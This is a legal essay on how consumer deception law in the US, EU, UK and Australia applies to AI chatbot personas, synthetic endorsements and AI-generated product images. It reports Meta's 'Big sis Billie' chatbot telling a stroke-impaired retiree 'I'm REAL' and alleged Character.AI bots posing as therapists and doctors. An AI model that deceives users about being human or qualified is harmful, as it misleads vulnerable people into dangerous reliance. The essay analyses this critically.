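# The likely-to-mislead test applied to AI outputs and AI personas

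## The law against misleading consumers, and three AI practices that test it

Consumer law in many countries forbids traders to mislead the people they sell to. The idea is centuries old. Gregory Dickinson's *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (2025) recounts fifteenth-century English disputes over undelivered wool and spoiled wine. Unlike the old law of fraud, the modern rule lets a regulator act before anybody has lost money, if a practice is *likely to mislead* an imagined ordinary consumer. Lawmakers wrote the rule with labels, brochures and salesmen in mind. Businesses now also address consumers through chatbots, invented people and AI-generated pictures, and the rule may not fit all of these equally well.

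The first practice involves an AI persona, meaning the name, character, voice, face or profession that an AI system presents to its users. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey whom a stroke had left confused, packed a bag to visit a young woman he had met on Facebook Messenger. She was "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character that Meta, Facebook's owner, had created. A notice at the top of the chat disclosed that AI generated the messages, but *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, found that the character's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name, and a blue check mark, which Meta uses to mark authentic profiles, appeared beside her picture. Wongbandue repeatedly asked whether Billie was real, and the chatbot replied, "I'm REAL".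 He fell on the way to the train and died three days later.

The other two cases are hypothetical but ordinary. In one, a company selling a herbal sleep remedy runs a video in which a man describes his first good night's sleep in ten years. A model generated the man, his voice and his story, so the video is a synthetic endorsement, meaning a recommendation attributed to a person who does not exist or who never gave it. In the other, an online shop illustrates a wool coat with a picture that a model generated from a written description. The picture makes a product claim about how the coat hangs and drapes. It may also make a provenance claim, that someone photographed the coat.

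### The three elements of deception

In the United States, the main prohibition is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, decided cases for decades without a single definition of "deceptive". In October 1983 it set one out in a letter to a congressional committee, now called the Policy Statement on Deception, which drew three elements from its past cases (FTC, 1983). First, there must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers. Second, the FTC must judge this from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, the representation, omission or practice must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. Two commissioners dissented. Older decisions had often referred to a "tendency"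 or "capacity" to deceive, and critics thought the new wording placed a heavier burden on the agency. The FTC adopted the statement in a 1984 decision, *Cliffdale Associates*, and still uses its definition.

Because the practice need only be *likely* to mislead, the Commission can win without producing a deceived customer. It also does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive. Evidence of intent only makes the agency's case easier. If a seller intended consumers to read an advertisement in a certain way, the Commission presumes that the reading is reasonable and infers that the claim mattered to them. For AI products, this means nobody has to settle what Billie "wanted" Wongbandue to believe, or whether any engineer at Meta foresaw that particular sentence.

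The Commission must determine what consumers took a practice to mean. With an express claim, such as "I'm REAL", the words settle this. Most disputes concern implied claims, for which the Commission relies on net impression, the overall message a consumer takes from the practice as a whole. The label on Listerine mouthwash put the phrase "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a mention of colds and sore throats. Neither phrase promised a cure, but the Commission found that their proximity conveyed to buyers that Listerine would cure, prevent or relieve colds. Most advertisements for the painkiller Anacin never used the word "established", yet the Commission held that many of them left the public believing that science had proved the drug superior. A federal appeals court upheld that approach, reasoning that the agency would otherwise have little recourse against advertisers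 who deceive through images and sound. The same reasoning applies directly to an AI-generated image of a face or a coat.

An omission can also be deceptive, but only when the missing fact would have corrected a reasonable expectation among consumers. A dealer who sells a nearly new car at close to list price, for example, has to disclose that it had hard use, since buyers will assume that it did not. In *Leonard Porter* (1976), by contrast, the Commission dismissed a complaint against sellers of unmarked craft goods in Alaska. Its staff had argued that buyers would assume that native Alaskans had made the goods by hand. The Commission refused to infer this from the goods' appearance, and the staff had presented no evidence of what buyers actually assumed. Similarly, the unlabelled picture of the coat misleads about its own origin only if shoppers assume that such pictures are photographs,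 and *Leonard Porter* suggests that a regulator might have to prove that they do.

The reasonable-consumer standard has a long history and many critics. Under it, a seller is not responsible for every outlandish misreading of a claim, and more than one reading can be reasonable. When a seller targets a group such as children or the terminally ill, the Commission judges the claim from the viewpoint of an ordinary member of that group.

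The materiality requirement excludes falsehoods that don't matter to consumers. The Commission presumes that express claims are material, on the theory that businesses don't pay to tell people things they don't care about. It also presumes materiality when a seller omits a fact that it knew, or should have known, an ordinary buyer would need, and it treats claims about health, safety, cost or a product's central characteristics as material. Sellers may rebut these presumptions. In other cases the Commission may look for evidence, such as a reliable consumer survey or proof that the product costs more than an otherwise comparable one without the advertised feature. Once it finds a claim material, it treats injury as likely and requires no separate proof of harm.

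According to the statement's endnotes, the Commission takes consumer preferences as given and does not ask whether they are objectively justified. A shopper who wants a human confidant, a real customer's opinion or a photograph of the actual coat therefore need not explain what is wrong with an AI-generated substitute, as long as the difference would probably change what the shopper does. Materiality also extends to conduct other than buying. The FTC once brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which customers would follow only after they owned the car. This broader scope matters in Wongbandue's case because he was not shopping, and a defender of Meta could argue that no purchase was at stake. Continuing to use a free service probably counts too, though the 1983 statement predates such services and does not settle the point.

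### The same rule in other legal systems

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD, must be written into national law by every member state. It covers what traders do before, during and after a sale, and since its amendment its definition of a product expressly includes digital services and digital content. Its central ban is on misleading actions, which include giving false information and presenting information in a way that deceives the average consumer even when every fact is correct. The rule on presentation is the European counterpart of net impression. The UCPD also bans misleading omissions, where a trader leaves out, hides or obscures information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or conceals that a communication is commercial. Aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence, are a separate category.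 A general clause also prohibits conduct that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort consumers' behaviour.

For misleading actions and omissions, the authority must also find that the practice changes, or probably would change, the average consumer's "transactional decision", as the UCPD calls it. This requirement is roughly equivalent to materiality in American law. Transactional decisions include decisions to pay, to keep a product or to do nothing, and the EU's Court of Justice has extended the concept to the decision to enter a shop. In the EU, as in the United States, a court can order a trader to stop without proof of intention, negligence or actual loss.

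An annex to the UCPD lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. For these, an authority has to prove only that the trader engaged in the practice, not that it was likely to change the average consumer's decision. Falsely posing as a consumer is on the list, so the sleep advertisement with the grey-haired man may be unlawful regardless of what viewers understood. The list is the same in every member state, and only a revision of the directive can change it. The European Commission's *Unfair commercial practices directive* page describes the directive as part of a current review of EU consumer law on digital fairness.

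Britain inherited this structure and has since changed it. Part 4 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2024), in force since 6 April 2025, keeps the misleading actions, the omissions and the list of banned practices. Some of the changes matter for AI. Under the UCPD, the false or deceptive information must concern one of several listed subjects, such as the nature of the product, its main characteristics, its price, or the trader's identity and qualifications. The British provision covers any matter relevant to a transactional decision. A false claim about the provenance of a shop picture is hard to class as a "main characteristic" of the coat it shows, but the British provision covers it if it would sway the buyer. Leaving certain basic information out of an offer to sell now breaks the law without any proof of a changed decision. A minister can also add to the list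 of banned practices by regulation, with Parliament's approval, so Britain could outlaw a particular AI practice without a new Act.

Australia's version is the simplest. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law forbids conduct in trade or commerce that is misleading or deceptive, or likely to mislead or deceive. It does not list the subjects a misleading claim must concern or require that the conduct change anyone's decision. Competitors sue one another under it as readily as consumers sue businesses. Courts ask whether the conduct would lead ordinary or reasonable members of its audience into error, and confusion alone is not enough.

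Only the FTC can sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act, but American states have their own statutes against unfair and deceptive practices. Dickinson (2024) points out in *The Patterns of Digital Deception* that state laws also let victims sue for themselves. State attorneys general have recently used the same statutes against AI companies. In October 2026, at least eight states accused OpenAI of hurting children and deceiving adults (Associated Press, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026). California sued the company in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims (Associated Press, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

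| System | Who can bring a case | Benchmark consumer | Must the case show a changed decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal (Section 5) | The FTC only | Reasonable consumer | No, but the claim must be material, which the FTC often presumes |
| US state statutes | Attorneys general; consumers themselves | Usually a reasonable consumer | The claim must generally be material; many states also require private plaintiffs to show a loss |
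| EU (UCPD) | National authorities, or bodies and competitors with a legitimate interest, as each state provides; consumers for redress | Average consumer | A *likely* change, except for listed practices |
| UK (2024 Act) | The Competition and Markets Authority, local trading standards, Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy | Average consumer | A *likely* change, except for listed practices and missing offer information |
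| Australia (section 18) | The national regulator; any person, including competitors | Ordinary or reasonable member of the audience | No, but a claimant who wants damages must prove loss |

The parts of the 2024 Act that give British consumers their own remedies are not yet in force. For now, according to the guidance site Business Companion, consumers still seek redress under the older 2008 regulations.

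Who sues, as shown in the table, may matter more in practice than the wording of any test. Dickinson argues that online deception needs no new substantive law because it "fits comfortably" within the existing rules, but that software has brought the cost of deceiving one more person close to zero. Reports of online fraud in the United States rose from 181,297 in 2019 to 358,882 in 2023, and the FTC can pursue a few dozen cases a year. Dickinson concludes that governments should coordinate public enforcement with private suits and leave general-purpose technology alone, since uniform restrictions also burden honest users. This argument is persuasive for plain fraud, but less so where deception is hard to prove. If a regulator must prove in each case what shoppers assumed about a picture, more lawyers will help only up to a point. A listed ban on specific conduct, such as posing as a customer,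 removes the need for that proof without restricting the technology itself.

### Deception and unfairness

American law treats unfairness as a separate wrong from deception, one that requires an injury rather than a false belief. Under a test that Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit to consumers or competition outweighs. The FTC's own example is home insulation. A seller who doesn't disclose how well a product resists heat may not be lying, but the Commission made sellers include a standard figure in their advertising because buyers could not protect themselves from a bad choice without a common measure. European law uses "unfair" as the general term, which includes misleading practices.

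The distinction matters for companion chatbots because a user can know that a character is software and still be harmed. In January 2026 Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI, an app on which people converse with invented characters. The complaint, Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), pleads both theories. Some of its allegations concern false beliefs. It alleges that chatbots claimed to be psychologists, therapists and doctors, and that the company promised safety while advertising that its characters "are good at pretending to be real". Other allegations would stand even if every user understood the product, such as the charge that the design fosters emotional attachment in children without adequate safeguards. These are allegations, and a ruling on them may take a long time. The company has since entered bankruptcy, where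 40 attorneys general have asked for protections for children and consumers in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

The EU's Digital Services Act reaches beyond deception by forbidding online platforms to use interface designs that manipulate users or impair their free choice. Dickinson objects that this covers offers that are truthful but unusually persuasive. The objection has some force, because a ban on manipulation has no test as definite as whether someone was led to a false belief. It is weaker against the American unfairness test, which requires a substantial injury and weighs it against the benefits.

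In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with state AI laws, as Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reported. The FTC was proposing to use deception law against compliance with state law while state attorneys general were preparing deception cases against AI companies over harm to users. The dispute is partly political, but it also depends on the legal question of what a company claims to its customers when it offers them a model's answers.

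That question comes first in any deception case, whether it involves a chatbot, an invented customer or a picture of a coat. A court or regulator has to work out what the trader claimed and to whom, since the same words can mean one thing to a programmer and another to a man recovering from a stroke. It then needs evidence that people in that audience would understand the claim that way. Both steps have to come before asking whether a disclosure, like the line of text that scrolled off Wongbandue's screen, corrected the impression.

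## The reasonable consumer and the average consumer

To decide whether a chatbot's words or a picture of a coat are likely to mislead, a court must first decide whose understanding counts. The standard has to fall somewhere between protecting every buyer from every mistake, which would forbid nearly all advertising, and protecting only experts, which would forbid hardly any. American and European judges both use a hypothetical consumer to set it. American judges started with a gullible consumer and moved towards a careful one, while the EU's Court of Justice started with a careful consumer and has recently accepted that this consumer has weaknesses.

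### From the credulous to the reasonable

In the 1930s a cosmetics company, Charles of the Ritz, sold a "Rejuvenescence Cream". The FTC ordered it to drop the name because the cream could not make skin young again. The company appealed, arguing that no straight-thinking person would believe that it could. In 1944 a federal appeals court in New York rejected the argument and held that the law protects the public, "that vast multitude which includes the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous", a phrase it took from an old trademark case. The court reasoned that worldly customers might see through the name, but others, like Ponce de León, were still looking for the fountain of youth. It added that the FTC did not need to poll the public about what the name meant.

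Taken literally, this rule would cover almost any sentence, because somebody will misread it. The FTC set a limit in 1963. Heinz W. Kirchner sold an inflatable swimming aid that was worn under a bathing suit, and advertised it as "invisible". The commissioners thought hardly anyone would take this to mean that it could not be seen at all. They wrote that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but an American baker who sells it under that name is not legally deceiving anyone. A seller is not liable for a misunderstanding confined to "an insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of the people it addresses.

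The 1983 statement quoted the pastry passage at length and made the reasonable consumer the general benchmark. The FTC's notes make the change smaller than the two phrases suggest. An interpretation can be reasonable even if most consumers do not share it and sophisticated ones would never be misled by it. Misleading a "significant minority of reasonable consumers" is enough (how large a minority is a question for survey evidence). If reasonable people take two meanings from a claim and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one, even if it is secondary and the main message is accurate.

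Suppose an app advertises "Talk to a nutritionist at 3 a.m." Most people who download it may well understand that the nutritionist is software. If a sizeable minority of sensible users expect a qualified person, the company is responsible for that reading too. The buyers of Rejuvenescence Cream might have qualified as such a minority. The reasonable consumer standard clearly removed protection only for the lone or eccentric misreader.

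The benchmark also identifies puffery, the legal term for boasts that ordinary buyers do not take seriously. The FTC generally does not pursue puffery, claims about taste, feel, appearance or smell, or honest opinions whose source and limits the buyer understands. Whether a boast counts as puffery depends as much on its context as on its wording. Jay Norris, a mail-order company, called a television antenna an "electronic miracle" and defended the phrase as puffery. The commissioners accepted that people use "miracle" loosely. But the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims about the antenna, and they concluded that it would make buyers more likely to believe those claims.

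Opinions lose their protection when the speaker does not honestly hold them, when they misstate the speaker's qualifications, or when listeners reasonably hear them as statements of fact. The FTC generally treats a representation of *expert* opinion as a representation of fact, because people are entitled to rely on experts, so a persona with "Dr" before its name that recommends a supplement "in my opinion" is not protected. An advertisement for "the friendliest companion you'll ever meet" is probably puffery. In Europe, the UCPD similarly preserves the ordinary advertising practice of making exaggerated statements that are not meant to be taken literally.

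The FTC is more cautious about suing over products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because a seller who wants repeat business has little to gain from lying about them. A chatbot subscription may be cheap and its customers may use it daily, but it is doubtful that they can easily evaluate it. Users can tell whether a conversation was pleasant more easily than they can tell who or what they were talking to, or whether the advice was sound.

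### A careful shopper for a common market

The average consumer in EU law comes from trade disputes. In the 1970s German law kept Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur, off the German market because it contained less alcohol than the law required of such drinks. Germany argued, among other things, that the rule protected consumers. In 1979 the Court of Justice ruled that a label stating the alcohol content would be enough. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, trace the average consumer to this preference for informing people over banning products. Schebesta and Purnhagen (2020), in *Island or Ocean*, stress that the Court developed the concept to test whether a national rule went further than it needed to. If an alert shopper could cope without the rule, it was an unjustified barrier to imports.

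So the Court first used the idea of the careful shopper to strike down consumer protections. In a 1995 case about Mars ice-cream bars, a German plaintiff complained that the wrappers advertised ten per cent extra with a coloured band covering far more than ten per cent of the surface. The Court replied, without a survey of ice-cream buyers, that reasonably circumspect consumers know that the size of such a marking need not match the increase.

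Courts still quote the definition of the average consumer from the 1998 case *Gut Springenheide* (C-210/96). A German company sold eggs in packs marked "6-Korn" (six-grain), although the six cereals made up only 60 per cent of the hens' feed. The German court asked whether it should find out what buyers actually expected or apply an objective notion of a buyer, open only to legal interpretation. The Court of Justice told it to consider the *presumed* expectations of an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". National judges can ordinarily work these out themselves, but a judge who has particular difficulty may commission an opinion poll or an expert report.

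The EU legislature adopted this formula in 2005 in recital 18 of the UCPD, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. The recital adds that judges should take account of social, cultural and linguistic factors, and that the test is "not a statistical test". National courts and authorities are to use their own judgment to determine the average consumer's typical reaction.

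The Court took a slightly more realistic view of the average consumer in *Teekanne* (2015). Earlier rulings had assumed that careful shoppers read ingredient lists. In this case, the packaging of a fruit tea showed raspberries and vanilla flowers, but the tea contained neither. Although the ingredient list was correct, the Court accepted that it might not be enough to undo the impression the packaging gave. The same reasoning could help someone complaining about an AI-generated picture of a coat.

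### Compass Banca

In the 2020s, a national court asked the Court of Justice directly, for the first time, whether its average consumer was realistic. The Court decided the case, *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), on 14 November 2024. When customers came to sign for a personal loan, Compass Banca also offered them insurance against risks unrelated to the loan. The policy was optional, and the bank maintained that it made this clear. The Italian competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, concluded that customers widely took the two for a single, inseparable offer. It blamed framing, the tendency of people to choose differently depending on how a choice is presented, and pointed out that people who borrow in this way usually need money quickly.

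The authority asked the bank to leave seven days between the two signatures. The bank thought this disproportionate and offered other commitments, which the authority found insufficient. In November 2019 the authority classed the practice as aggressive and fined the bank €4.7 million. The bank lost before a regional court in 2021 and appealed to Italy's Council of State, which referred five questions to the EU Court of Justice. The first and most general was whether the average consumer is *homo economicus*, a perfectly rational actor, or whether the law should take account of research showing that people have limited attention and make predictable errors when they decide.

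The judges never used the term *homo economicus* and instead examined the parts of the old definition. According to the Court, "reasonably well-informed" refers to what any consumer can be presumed to know, and does not extend to facts about the particular transaction. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on the ruling from Recent developments in European Consumer Law, sensibly concludes that consumers need not look for information that the trader has a duty to give them. British law now has a similar rule. The law firm Lewis Silkin explains that, under the 2024 Act, the average consumer cannot be expected to know what a trader conceals, even if the information was available from another source.

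The Court added that a consumer can be "reasonably observant and circumspect" and still have cognitive biases. Its earlier judgments had already accepted that people pay more attention to some kinds of goods than to others, that they may fail to grasp the details of technical contracts, and that a trader can mislead them by stressing one piece of information at the expense of another. The Court concluded that constraints such as cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's capacity to decide.

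It then limited this concession. The mere risk that a practice triggers a bias does not make the practice unfair. An authority must have "duly established" that, in the particular circumstances, the practice would materially distort the behaviour of a reasonably careful person. A practice that would mislead only "a very credulous or naïve consumer" is not prohibited, a passage that Luzak (2025) singled out as reassuring in *European “consumer” notion*. The New York judges of 1944, by contrast, had explicitly said that the law protects the credulous.

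The Court found that the bank's practice of offering a loan and an unrelated insurance policy together is not on the UCPD's list of banned practices. Nor is it aggressive in itself, because it involves no harassment, coercion or pressure. It could still be misleading if it left customers thinking that they could not have the loan without the insurance. The Court left that decision to the Italian judges but told them to consider that borrowers are normally in need, that the contracts were complex, that the two offers came together, and that customers had little time. An authority that has found a trader's practice unfair may order that trader to allow a cooling-off period, unless a less burdensome measure would work equally well. It may not impose one on traders generally as a precaution.

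Commentators disagree about how much changed: some saw nothing new, and others saw a victory for behavioural economics. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, partly approves and partly criticises the ruling, and thinks it gives judges room to define the average consumer differently. Hinrichs and De Hert call it a very cautious adaptation with a rather high threshold of proof, and they expect national courts to diverge over when a distortion is "duly established". They also note that the Court passed over the Italian judges' suggestion that modern markets call for stronger protection. Regulators benefit mainly because a defendant can no longer dismiss behavioural evidence by saying that the average consumer is rational by definition. But they must now gather that evidence about the specific practice.

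### How judges use the figure

To test how far the formula guides decisions, Schebesta and Purnhagen collected all 28 judgments up to May 2019 in which the Court of Justice mentioned the average consumer of the UCPD. Fifteen concerned strict questions of interpretation, such as whether the list of banned practices is complete, and in one more the Court did not interpret the directive. They coded the remaining twelve with text-analysis software.

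They found no clear pattern in how the Court interprets the average consumer, except that it treats price in principle as a decisive factor for that consumer. In otherwise similar disputes, the judges sometimes asked how consumers would perceive the trader's message, and sometimes asked only whether the information was accurate, complete and sufficient, mentioning the average consumer only as a formality. In *Dyson*, a case about vacuum cleaners whose energy labels did not mention the test conditions, the Court used the EU rules on energy labels to determine what mattered to consumers.

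The guidance to national judges varied just as much. In a case on prepaid SIM cards with paid services already switched on, the Court all but decided the outcome and left the Italian court to verify the facts. In a case on computers sold only with pre-installed software, it left the question open. Twelve judgments are a small sample, and they predate *Compass Banca*, but they suggest that the definition alone does little to decide cases.

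*The National Lives of EU Consumer Standards*, a December 2025 review by Esposito, Grochowski and colleagues, draws on national reporters' reading of case law from 19 jurisdictions, including EU member states, the UK, Switzerland, Türkiye and Serbia. It then re-sorts the EU judgments into the categories found in the national ones, to compare what judges assume consumers know and can do, and how much effort they think consumers should make.

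National courts mostly agree with the Court of Justice, and tend to assume that the average consumer has common sense about how markets or particular products work. They depart from the Court's approach in two ways. First, some courts reduce or remove protection for people they see as different from ordinary consumers, such as buyers of luxury goods or sophisticated financial products. Esposito and colleagues call this the "above-average" exception and regard it as a divergence from EU law. Second, judges can be more lenient toward consumers than the Court of Justice, and often expect less effort from people faced with fine print. Esposito and colleagues also find that national courts rarely use the UCPD's separate concept of the vulnerable consumer, and prefer to adjust the average consumer standard to the audience in question.

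Both departures could matter for AI products. A trader might argue that anyone who pays for an advanced AI model is an enthusiast who knows its limits, and a judge inclined to apply the above-average exception might agree. Leniency toward consumers who don't read the fine print would help a user who never opened the terms disclosing that a company's "advisers" are software.

Australia uses a plainer benchmark, the ordinary or reasonable member of the class that the trader addresses. The leading authority is the High Court's ruling in *Campomar v Nike* (2000), a dispute over a perfume sold as "Nike Sport Fragrance" by a company unconnected with Nike. Judges disregard extreme or fanciful reactions, but the class includes the gullible as well as the astute. The High Court has also declined to assume that these consumers know too much. In a 2013 case on broadband advertisements with a prominent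 price and a less prominent condition, a lower court had assumed viewers knew that providers often bundle internet and telephone services. The High Court thought this unrealistic for people who give an advertisement only passing attention.

Australian courts consider a representative member of a class when a trader addresses the public at large. When a trader deals with an identified individual, they consider that individual, including what the trader knew about the person. This distinction suits chatbots unusually well. An advertisement for Big sis Billie addresses a class, but the message "I'm REAL" went to one man in answer to his question. An Australian judge would have to decide which kind of conduct the message was, and the more a chatbot tailors its replies to the user, the weaker the case for judging them by a representative member's reaction.

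### Describing people and prescribing care

Much of the inconsistency in these cases arises because courts use the reasonable or average consumer for two purposes. They use it to describe how people behave, so that they can predict whether a practice will mislead, and to prescribe how careful people ought to be before the law will help them. "Reasonable" can carry either meaning, and so can "average", since the UCPD states that the average consumer test is not a statistical one. The Danish pastry passage is mostly descriptive, since it depends on how few people make the mistake. The Mars ruling is mostly prescriptive. When the German court in *Gut Springenheide* asked the Court of Justice to choose between the two approaches, the Court kept both by relying on the consumer's presumed expectations and allowing a poll in hard cases.

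A hypothetical case shows why the choice matters. A hotel-booking site has a chat window in which a language model, presented as "Emma" with a photograph and a typing indicator, recommends rooms she "loved". A small link labelled "How this chat works" leads to a page explaining that Emma is a language model. Some customers who paid extra for Emma's favourite room complain.

A judge who wants to describe how people behave will ask what visitors to the site actually believed. If a reliable survey shows that many took Emma for an employee who had slept in the hotel, and that this influenced their choice, the site has probably misled them. This judge will accept that few consumers open links of that kind. A judge who wants to prescribe how much care people should take will ask what an observant and circumspect visitor would have done. That visitor knows in 2026 that companies automate their chat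 windows, notices that Emma answers in two seconds at midnight, and can follow a link. This judge would conclude from the same survey only that many customers were careless, and would find for the site.

Neither judge is misapplying the law. Recent developments in European Consumer Law argues that recital 18, by telling judges to rely on their own judgment, in effect leaves them to decide how much protection consumers should have, which behavioural research cannot settle. That seems right, but it makes results harder to predict. *Compass Banca* narrows the gap between the two judges somewhat, because the second can no longer ignore evidence that a face, a first name and a warm tone influence careful people too. The idea of effort proposed by Esposito and colleagues may narrow it further. A court could openly ask how much effort a customer should have to make to discover that Emma is software,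 and most judges would find that easier to answer than how rational the customer is.

Prescription does not always favour the trader, either. Wongbandue asked Billie repeatedly whether she was real. A person who doubts what he sees and puts the question directly has done about as much as anyone can demand of a circumspect consumer, and a false answer defeats precisely the care that the law prescribes. Meta's defenders would point to the notice at the top of the chat and to the general knowledge that such characters are artificial. Those arguments are much stronger against a user who never asked. (His stroke raises the separate question of benchmarks for particular groups.)

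A judge who uses the reasonable consumer to describe real people will find fewer of them misled by a chat window if the public gets used to chatbots, and more if synthetic voices and faces improve. If the standard instead prescribes a level of care, it changes only when judges decide to change it. The same problem already arises outside consumer law, because the EU AI Act refers to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person in its rule on when a company must tell people that they are dealing with a machine.

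### The dispute over the Digital Fairness Act

When the European Commission consulted on a Digital Fairness Act, its planned reform of consumer law for online markets, it asked whether the definition of the average consumer should better reflect how people behave online, as Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* reported. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, a March 2026 checklist from BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, called for a definition that reflects "all consumers' potential vulnerability online". It also called for fairness by design and by default to become part of the professional diligence that the law expects of traders. The DSA Observatory (2026), an academic research project on EU platform regulation, had already proposed a related concept of "digital professional diligence", under which a trader who exploits a consumer's digital vulnerability would breach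 the general clause of the UCPD.

The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) opposed redefining the average consumer, warning that this and a blanket duty of fairness by design would create "vague standards that upend settled principles of EU law". *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, saw no need to fundamentally revise the benchmark but suggested writing the Court's recent case law into the recitals of the new act.

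The industry is half right to call the benchmark "settled". Its wording has barely changed since 1998, and the 19-jurisdiction review found national courts broadly in line with it, but Schebesta and Purnhagen's twelve cases suggest that the reasoning behind the results is less settled. BEUC has the stronger argument about realism, but if everyone online is potentially vulnerable, as its remedy assumes, the benchmark alone no longer separates unfair practices from ordinary persuasion, and judges would need a further rule. CERRE's suggestion is modest, but it would at least stop traders in every member state from rearguing *Compass Banca*.

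The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, a proposal published on 11 November 2026, would repeal the UCPD and replace it with a regulation, which applies in every member state without national legislation. According to the explanatory memorandum, the general clause and the provisions on misleading and aggressive practices carry over and the level of protection stays the same. Those provisions are built around the average consumer, so the memorandum suggests that this standard would continue. CERRE and DIGITALEUROPE seem to have come closer to what they wanted on this point than BEUC did.

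The proposal's new provisions mostly bypass the benchmark. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a new chapter contains nearly twenty specific obligations, including on deceptive interfaces, influencer marketing and in-game currencies, and any breach of them counts as unfair in itself, as with the practices already on the UCPD's list. The European Commission could also add deceptive designs to a list of banned ones without a new act of the legislature, much as a British minister can.

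Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the act would confirm that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. The law would then clearly cover someone who keeps talking to a companion character because of a false belief about it, even if they pay nothing. The researchers welcome the power to extend the list of banned designs, and object that this power is limited to digital practices although the act also covers shops and doorstep selling.

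Just before the proposal was published, BEUC backed it in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), praising its clear red lines. The technology trade group CCIA complained in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026) that it duplicates existing law. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, credited the Commission with years of serious work but argued that the proposal still leaves too much for users to do. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions and can still reopen the old debate about how careful consumers should have to be. Even if they agree quickly, the new rules would apply only twelve months after the act enters into force, so for now European courts will continue to judge AI personas by the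 average consumer standard from *Gut Springenheide*, as it stands after *Compass Banca*.

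## Adjusting the test for vulnerable audiences

The observant and circumspect consumer of the case law has little in common with a seven-year-old, or with Thongbue Wongbandue after his stroke. Under American, EU and British law, a court can adjust for this by judging a practice by its effect on an ordinary member of a vulnerable group instead of the general public. That ordinary member is still an imagined person. A court that takes the viewpoint of children asks what an ordinary child would make of an advertisement, and it can disregard a child with very odd ideas just as it disregards an adult who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The legal systems differ mainly in what triggers the adjustment.

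### What triggers the adjustment

In the United States, the FTC adjusts the test when a practice targets a particular group. Its 1983 statement gave children, the elderly and the terminally ill as examples, and noted that the facts of each case determine whether a group counts. The FTC cited *Travel King* (1975), where the complaint accused sellers of exploiting the hopes of seriously ill people with trips for an "operation" that did not exist. The adjustment can also assume a more knowledgeable audience, as when the FTC judges a drug advertisement addressed to doctors by what doctors know.

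For children, the 1983 statement relies on a case about a toy robot. In the autumn of 1961, the Ideal Toy Corporation advertised its Robot Commando on national television. The commercial showed a boy giving orders into a microphone while the words "voice controlled" appeared on the screen, and the robot advanced, turned and fired. The actual robot did not respond to words. A child had to blow into the microphone and then set a knob to one of five positions, so a child who said "turn left" with the knob at "turn right" would see it turn right. The hearing examiner who first decided the case wrote that false advertising aimed at children exploits a group "unqualified by age or experience" to suspect exaggeration.

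The commissioners' opinion in the FTC's *In the Matter of Ideal Toy Corporation* (1964) depended on that sentence less than later citations suggest. They found that the commercial would mislead adults, let alone the young children it mainly addressed, so the company would have lost under the general benchmark too. They did not adopt a child's viewpoint on the points where it might have changed the result. The examiner had also objected that the commercial did not make clear that the robot needed batteries, sold separately, and that a doll called Thumbelina rolled over on screen only because a girl lying beside it tilted the bed. The commissioners dismissed both charges because they saw no sign that a substantial part of the audience expected batteries in the box, and they thought the commercial showed plainly enough why the doll rolled. A small child would probably not have worked out that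 the girl's weight was tilting the bed. The children's viewpoint did help show that the robot claim was material, since a toy that obeys speech is more thrilling to a child than one with a knob. The FTC still lists the decision among those behind its notice to toy companies about unlawful advertising.

EU law has a similar rule for practices directed at a particular group. The European Union added a further provision, Article 5(3) of the UCPD, for practices that harm vulnerable people whether or not the trader was aiming at them. In a study of the provision, Ondrejová (2025), in *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC*, sets out its cumulative conditions:

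1. The practice must be likely to distort economic behaviour substantially.
2. It must be likely to do so only for a clearly identifiable group, whose members are particularly vulnerable to the practice or the product because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity.
3. The trader could reasonably have been expected to foresee this.

Ordinary advertising exaggeration remains lawful even when it is aimed at vulnerable consumers. Ondrejová reads the Court of Justice's case law to mean that even they will not conclude from the slogan "eat your apples" that apples make doctors unnecessary.

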